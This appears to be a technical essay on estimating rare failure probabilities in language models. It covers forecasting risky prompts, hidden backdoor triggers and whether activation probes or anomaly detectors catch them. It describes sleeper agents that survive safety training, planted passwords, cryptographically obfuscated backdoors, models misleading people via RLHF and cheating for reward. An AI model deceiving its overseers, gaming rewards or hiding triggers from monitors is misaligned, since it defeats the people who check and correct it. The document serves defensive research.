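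*Iterative Unalignment* introduces a method that retrains a copy of the model to produce the failure often, then reweights the copy's answers as Angell and colleagues do. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, because otherwise the copy may learn to fail in only one way, and the estimate will usually leave out the other ways. A separate score, such as the average log-probability of a target word, guides the training, so the method needs no example of the failure.

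In most of the tests, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. The true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately by running the model normally and adding up the probability it gives the target token at each step until the token appears. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. The smallest of these reference values, near 10⁻⁹, had standard errors of only about 1%.

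On GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates made from 128 answers by the retrained copy typically fell within a factor of 15 of the true value, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Including the compute used for retraining, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. When the answer had to contain three particular tokens in any order, the largest gain was only 11-fold, and for the more common events retraining used more compute than it saved. These are the best-checked estimates for whole answers, but the failures they cover are simple, and 10⁻⁹ is still a hundred million times higher than the rate of 10⁻¹⁷ in the example above.

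### Forecasting the risk of untested prompts

To get from single prompts to a whole deployment, one also has to estimate how r(x) varies between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They convert each prompt's probability p of eliciting the behavior into a score,

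ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is nearly a straight line when ψ is large. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and if the straight line continues, it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the highest p is therefore 10⁻² among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A developer could use prompts that almost never cause a serious failure to predict one in a much larger set.

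Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when 900 requests were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

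The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most experiments also defined failure narrowly, with p as the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Calculating this takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way to give the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per request and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in them. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the probabilities involved were much higher.

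They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single random answer, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The probability of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no individual prompt is risky. A million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure, have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Forecasts of this chance based on 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half that of the bell-curve method.

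All these forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which corresponds to K = 1 in the transfer rule. They account for a deployment's size, but not for changes in what people ask or in what the model can infer about the date. The deployments in the experiments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real prompts during deployment. This would make them less vulnerable to changes in the distribution, but it would come too late to inform a decision about release.

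Angell and colleagues combined the two kinds of estimate. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each of 7,725 prompts, each a rewritten request, then used 30% of the prompts to predict the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewrites of the same request in both groups, so the new prompts closely resembled the tested ones.

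## Whether a hidden trigger escapes methods that read activations

Whether a hidden trigger escapes these methods depends on what it does to the activations. It may combine features that ordinary inputs already contain, use a direction in activation space that no ordinary input uses, or push a familiar feature far outside its usual range. The three hypothetical cases below illustrate these possibilities with invented numbers. In each, a tester runs the model on 65,536 inputs from D, records the activations and sees no failure.

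### Three ordinary features that coincide

Suppose three entries of the final activation each equal 1 when a different feature is present in the input and 0 when it is absent. The model fails exactly when all three features are present. As with Hilton's three neurons, each feature appears in one input in a thousand, independently of the others, so the true probability of failure is 10⁻⁹.

The tester sees each feature about 66 times, but has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of seeing all three together. The standard error is about 12% for each measured frequency and about 21% for their product. The tester can therefore estimate the probability of about 10⁻⁹ fairly closely without seeing a failure, but only if someone has identified the three features and knows they are independent.

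QLD would not find this product by itself. It splits each activation into two parts, and the shortest vector that causes a failure points along all three features. If the model responds to their sum, QLD counts a failure only if some run contains all three, so it does no better than direct counting. A better split would put one feature in one part and two in the other, but some run would still have to contain those two features together, and a sample of this size includes such a run only about 6% of the time. With three parts, one for each feature, recombination would give the right answer.

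Fitting a curve does not solve the problem either. Suppose the model fails when the sum of the three entries is above 2.5. The sum averages 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.055, so a Gaussian fit puts the threshold 46 standard deviations above the mean and gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. GA-AMLS, with the default Student-t distribution of Parulekar and Liu, would give about 9 × 10⁻⁹, ignoring the model's final normalization. That is only nine times too high, but the agreement is accidental, because nearly all of this probability comes from activations that no input produces, in which one feature has 2.5 times its normal strength and the other two are absent. If the model instead fails only when each entry is above 0.5, the same distribution gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, about a million times too low.

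The Alignment Research Center hopes to find such products by analyzing the network. In its example, a catastrophe detector flags an action that is too large in 20 directions at once. If an estimator can find the feature behind each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying the frequencies gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Cumulant propagation, the method of Wu and colleagues, is not suited to this because it works only when the corrections to a Gaussian are small. The sum of the three rare features has a skewness of 18, so the corrections would be very large.

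David Matolcsi, who worked at the center for a year, questions the independence assumption in a series of LessWrong posts on its research. He imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears twice in 10,000 samples, multiplying their frequencies gives a probability of 8 in a trillion, but the properties could easily be correlated. If 1% of the prompts with one property had all three, the true probability would be 2 in a million, which is 250,000 times higher, and the tester would still probably see no failure in those samples. The correlation comes from the prompts people write, so the model's weights might not reflect it.

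### A direction that no sample uses

Suppose one entry of the activation is exactly 0 in all 65,536 runs. The trigger sets this entry to 1, and the model fails when the entry is above 0.5. The true probability of failure could plausibly be anything from zero to 4.6 in 100,000, the 95% upper bound for a sample of this size. QLD returns zero whatever the true probability is, because all the activations it recombines have a zero in that entry.

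Fitting a distribution does not help, because whitening divides by the standard deviation, which is zero in this direction. The tester can drop the direction, which makes the estimate zero, or add a small constant to each variance so that the division works. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the constant the tester chooses. With the default Student-t distribution, a constant of 0.01 puts the failure 5 units from the mean and gives an estimate of 2 in 1,000. A constant of 0.0001 gives 3 in 100 million, and 0.000001 gives 3 in 10 trillion.

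An earlier step in the network may contain more information. If the entry is the output of a ReLU unit, it is zero whenever the unit's input is negative. That input might average −8 with a standard deviation of 1, so the tester could fit a distribution to its variation even if the output were zero on every run. A Gaussian fit gives a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ that the unit becomes active, but this estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

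Deducing the probability from the weights has its clearest advantage when a trigger is hidden, because the weights leading to a direction in activation space exist even if no sample activates that direction. Suppose a unit becomes active only when 30 independent random input bits are all 1. A tester would almost certainly never see it active, but an estimator that identified the condition in the weights could multiply 30 probabilities of one-half and get about one in a billion.

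### A familiar feature far outside its usual range

In the third case, the trigger appears in one input in 100 million. It pushes a feature 10 units above its mean, which makes the model fail. On the other inputs, the feature stays within a few units of the mean. A unit is the width of the fitted distribution, which is the standard deviation if the distribution is Gaussian.

The true probability is 10⁻⁸. A Gaussian gives a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ for values beyond 10 units, which is about 10¹⁵ times too low. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 9,000 times too high. QLD would almost certainly return zero, because no sampled value of the feature comes near 10.

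Counting failures directly is enough to reject the Student-t estimate. If that estimate were right, the tester would expect about six failures in 65,536 runs, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. But the sample does not contradict the Gaussian estimate, which is much further from the truth and errs in the more dangerous direction because it is too low.

A Student-t distribution with 16 or 17 degrees of freedom would give about the right answer, but the tester can't learn this from the sample. The feature may follow a Gaussian exactly on ordinary inputs, while the triggered inputs form a separate cluster. If the trigger were ten times rarer, or never occurred in D, the tester would almost certainly see the same activations and get the same estimate. So even a perfect fit to the ordinary inputs would not reveal the probability of failure.

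Real activations can be just as sensitive to the assumed tail, as Parulekar and Liu found with hexadecimal strings.

Deduction can avoid relying on an assumed tail only if the input distribution D specifies how often the trigger occurs. If the trigger is an unusual string, analyzing the weights might reveal it but can't show how often people will type it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define more realistic input distributions. An estimator could then, in principle, calculate how often that model produces the string. But if D is known only through a sample that never contains the string, analyzing the weights can't determine how often the string occurs in D.

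### Where perturbation and anomaly detection do better

Latent adversarial training and anomaly detection can succeed where the estimators fail, because they don't have to estimate how often the trigger occurs. The table compares all the methods on the three cases.

| Method | Three ordinary features | Unused direction | Feature 10 units out |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | Almost always zero | Zero | Almost always zero |
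| GA-AMLS | 9 × 10⁻⁹ or 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, depending on how the model combines the features | Depends on a constant added for whitening | About 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Deduction from weights | Right if it finds the features and any correlations | Can be right if the weights show what activates the direction | Can be right if D specifies the trigger's frequency |
| Latent adversarial training | Can reach the failure | Can reach the failure | Only with a large enough perturbation |
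| Anomaly detection | Poor if the model has many rare features | Easy to flag | Good, but weaker in high dimensions |

Latent adversarial training can perturb a direction that no sample uses. In the constructed cases, a change just over 0.5 in the unused entry causes the failure. For the three ordinary features, a change of length 1.44, divided equally among them, raises their sum to 2.5. The third case needs a perturbation of about 10 units, so training with a limit of 6 would miss it.

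Even with a large enough limit on the perturbations, the training may not find the failure, because the inner step follows the gradient of the loss. If a later ReLU unit stays inactive until the features are almost strong enough to cause the failure, small perturbations may have no effect on the harmful output, so the gradient doesn't point toward the failure. Networks with smoother activation functions do have a gradient there, but it may be very small.

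Anomaly detection can't catch a hidden trigger until the trigger appears in an input, but it is easier when the trigger produces an unusual activation. For example, a detector can readily flag an activation of 1 where every trusted run had a 0. If normal activations are Gaussian and the trigger shifts one feature by 10 standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance separates triggered runs from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.98 in 512 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the AUROC falls to about 0.78, because random variation in the other directions hides more of the shift.

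The three ordinary features may be harder to notice. A run that contains all of them would stand out in a model with no other rare features, but less so in a model with many. Suppose a model has 10,000 independent features, each active on one input in a thousand. A normal run then has about 10 active features and a triggered run about 13. A detector that flags any run with 19 or more active features would flag 0.7% of normal runs and only 5% of triggered ones. An unusual activation therefore tends to make extrapolation harder and anomaly detection easier, while a trigger made of ordinary features tends to have the opposite effect.

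Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an extreme example of an ordinary-looking trigger, which Thomas Read discovered. It uses a logical formula built from gates, each of which computes "and" or "or". With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the original formula is "x₃ and x₄". The version with the backdoor, writing "and" as multiplication, is

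((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃.

This simplifies to "x₁x₂x₃ or x₄x₃", so it differs from the original only when the first three input bits are 1 and the last is 0. A formula of the same type with 30 input bits differs from the original on one input in a billion. Yet at every gate, each possible combination of incoming values occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so a detector that checks the gates one at a time detects nothing unusual when the trigger is present.

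Simplifying the formula exposes the trigger. With 30 input variables, the simplified formula contains the term x₁x₂…x₂₉, which equals 1 on only about one in 540 million random inputs, so a detector could reasonably flag any input that makes it equal 1. Whether a rare trigger produces unusual activations therefore depends on how the network arranges the computation.

### When a defender can recognize a trigger

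Christiano and colleagues also ask when a defender can recognize a trigger at all. They study a game with four steps:

1. An attacker chooses an input distribution D and a normal function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. The game draws a random trigger from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
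4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, so it can calculate every intermediate value. The game also gives the defender the input, because earlier work by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model alone can detect. A method that estimates failure probabilities before the trigger arrives would face the same obstacle.

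With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender can win almost every time if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot.

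The defender's winning strategy is to predict how a normal function would answer the suspicious input. The defender takes a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the given function's answers, and learns a new function from them. The batch is small enough that it probably includes no input whose answer the backdoor changed. The defender repeats this with many batches, takes a majority vote on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function. Unlike an estimator, this defender benefits when the trigger is rarer, because the attacker then has to choose a more unusual function.

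The general strategy takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class that some efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found an even faster defense that requires no learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. With random input bits, the probability of reaching a particular leaf at depth 30 is about one in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has at most about a one in a million chance of reaching any leaf that deep. The defender can flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

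No such defense works for every efficient program. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a program so that any efficient defender does barely better than guessing, even when given the whole program and the trigger. This result also applies to methods that read activations, because the defender could already calculate every intermediate value.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although a trained network could be hard to interpret in a less formal sense. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer can also observe the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the program could easily recognize the trigger.

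The positive results may not carry over to deceptive models either. The game requires an attack that works for a randomly chosen trigger, but deception that arises during training doesn't have to meet that requirement. The voting strategy is also less convincing for deceptive models, because it trains new functions, and a similar training process produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about methods like the one for decision trees, which examine how a model reached its answer. If a detector could identify the mechanism a model uses to infer that it is in training, it might work regardless of how the deception arose, but they have few examples of such detectors.

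### Hashes and planted passwords

Cryptography can also make a failing input practically impossible to find while leaving its probability easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a particular hash, so red-teaming and importance sampling would fail. But if we treat the hash as random, the probability of any particular output is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

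An estimator that reads activations can miss a planted password. Suppose a model hashes its input and fails if the result matches a value stored in its weights. If the stored value is random, 10⁻⁷⁷ is a sensible estimate of the probability of failure. But an attacker may have chosen a password and stored its hash. That value looks just as random, and ordinary inputs produce the same kind of activations, so the estimator again gives 10⁻⁷⁷. If the input distribution D generates the password with probability 10⁻²⁰, the estimate is 10⁵⁷ times too low. Finding the error would require guessing the password or learning how the attacker chose the value.

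The Alignment Research Center responds to such objections that an estimator only has to use the information that was available to the model or to the process that trained it, and doesn't have to solve every hard problem. Its example is a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula, which means making every clause in the formula true. A typical clause is "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". Computer scientists widely believe that, in the worst case, no efficient method can approximate the share of inputs that satisfy such a formula.

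It is still possible to make a reasonable guess at the share of combinations that make every clause true. A clause with three different variables is true for seven of the eight combinations of their values, so treating C clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)ᶜ. For one of the center's examples, with three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 0.67 and the true share is 20 of 32 combinations, or 0.625. Accounting for visible structure can improve the guess. If one variable appears in 20 clauses and never with a "not", setting it to true satisfies all 20, and taking this into account raises the estimate about sevenfold.

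If someone picked the formula at random, (7/8)ᶜ is a reasonable estimate of the share of inputs that satisfy it, because it is the average over all the formulas they might have picked. The estimate could be terrible if training selected the formula because certain inputs satisfy it. But training made this selection with limited computation, so the center argues that an equally efficient process could keep track of how it happened. It therefore plans to update the estimator alongside the model's training.

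This reply is stronger when the attacker planted the password through poisoned training examples, because the password is then in the training data and an estimator that followed the training could use it. If the attacker instead edited the finished weights, the training process contains no record of the password.

Matolcsi discusses an old example of Paul Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees a particular trigger, the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, and people will probably have enough computing power to find the correct ones someday. But any distribution D that developers construct beforehand gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so even an exactly correct estimate for D could be too small to be useful. Matolcsi expects that training the model to reduce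 this estimate would have no reliable effect, because noise would swamp the signal. He reports that the center acknowledges the problem but hasn't proposed a solution.

### Whether an estimator can match the model's information

Matolcsi also objects that the center has not explained what it means to know a probability "as well as the model does". This could mean that the estimator should use all the information training built into the weights. Matolcsi writes that he tried to understand this idea throughout his year at the center and still can't explain it.

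Another possible meaning is that a scheming model has its own estimate of when its trigger will appear, and developers should extract this estimate. Matolcsi finds this meaning clear but doubts that low probability estimation would help, because the relevant information is in the activations of the one run in which the model makes its plan, not in the distribution of activations over many inputs. Extracting it would require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

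Matolcsi's biggest worry is that low probability estimation may not work at all, because realistic behaviors are too complicated. Suppose we give ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and want to estimate the probability that it writes a response of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web while writing, the probability of that ending also depends on what it finds.

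This is a strong argument against being able to estimate arbitrary behavior accurately. It is weaker against the center's more limited aim of detecting that a model sometimes causes harm on purpose, which Xu argues would require only a very rough estimate. But even a rough estimate has to account for deliberate harm, and the password example shows that an estimator can leave it out completely.

When Matolcsi wrote, the center's published results were QLD, which had performed worse than importance sampling, and a mathematical result in a simplified setting. Wu and colleagues have since outperformed sampling on some random networks. Their result answers part of his complaint about the lack of progress, but it doesn't address his examples, which involve trained models and realistic inputs. Matolcsi is more hopeful about using much simpler estimates as a training signal, and about anomaly detection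 as one of several safety methods.

### Evidence from planted backdoors

Cryptographic triggers show what is possible in the worst case, but the backdoors researchers have planted in language models have often been easy to detect from activations. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested such detection on models from an earlier project. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one of these models, which behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024.

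The test used a linear probe, which measures how far an activation lies along one direction. To find the direction, the researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of texts that had nothing to do with the trigger. In one text, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes. In the other, it answers no. The probe then gives a new prompt x the score

s(x) = u · h(x),

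where u is the direction that separates the two answers and h(x) is the activation at the end of the prompt. A high score predicts that the model will defect.

Such probes had AUROC scores above 0.99. They worked on several base models, triggers and training methods, and on two kinds of bad behavior, insulting the user and writing code with security holes. Anthropic attributes this to a prominent direction in the models' activations that represents whether a prompt will cause defection.

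In these models, the direction the trigger relied on was also active on simple questions and answers, so the researchers could find it without seeing the trigger. A tester could use a probe for this direction to choose a feature to monitor, or to measure how far ordinary inputs are from causing a defection. Turning that distance into a probability would still require an assumption about the tail of the distribution. The AUROC comes from prompts that include the trigger, and it doesn't measure how often such prompts occur.

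Later tests with planted backdoors had more mixed results. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance at detecting Lyons Keenan and colleagues' biography trigger, although their own method detected it well. This is consistent with Anthropic's result because the Mahalanobis distance combines every direction, while a probe uses one chosen direction. But it shows that a detector can miss information that another method can read from the same model.

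A backdoor that researchers plant may also be unusually easy to detect. They train the model on many examples in which one cue separates good behavior from bad, so a single strong feature is an efficient way to learn the difference. Defection that arises during ordinary training might depend on many cues, or on a conclusion that the model reaches only after a long chain of reasoning. In the second case, a probe that reads the activation at the end of the prompt could run before the model has reached that conclusion. Anthropic left open whether its result would hold for deception that developers had not trained on purpose.

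The evidence is mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites work in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, with AUROC scores from 0.96 to 0.999. It also cites a finding that different misaligned models develop similar linear representations of deception, which would help a probe built on one model work on another.

However, the same paper argues that these successes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. A model that sincerely treats a harmful action as justified may have no such conflict for a deception probe to detect. A detector that compares whole computations might still work, but it would need trusted runs in which the model had different reasons for its behavior.

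*Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* provides more direct evidence against a general solution. It studies models that learn to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback, and claims that simple probes don't generalize to this deception. The behavior is closer than a planted backdoor to the case that matters here, since nobody chose to train for it. It may still differ from a deliberate plan to wait for a trigger, because a model could learn to write persuasive wrong answers without representing them as deceptive.

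Haselhorst and colleagues try to detect another tendency that can arise in training, cheating on tasks to get a high reward. They look for it in activations on ordinary prompts, which give the model no chance to cheat. As with planted backdoors, this works only with a clean reference model and prompts that bring out the difference between the two models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that probing can show that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. Even a very accurate probe may detect a by-product of the decision to defect, and it would then miss a model that makes the same decision without that by-product.

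### What training can hide

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that planted backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely. These models misbehaved less often on the red team's inputs but still responded to the real trigger.

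Adversarial training can make even a perfect estimator less informative about a hidden trigger. Suppose a model mistakes one test input in a million for its trigger, and adversarial training reduces such mistakes to one in a trillion. Its failure rate on D falls by a factor of a million, and the estimate correctly falls with it, but the model is just as dangerous when the trigger appears. Xu's argument depends on these rare mistakes, which now provide a much smaller signal. A low estimate after adversarial training is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same estimate would have been before it.

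Matolcsi also raises the risk that training a model on the estimate itself could improve the estimate without making catastrophic behavior less likely. More generally, optimizing a model against a monitor that reads its activations can make the monitor less reliable.
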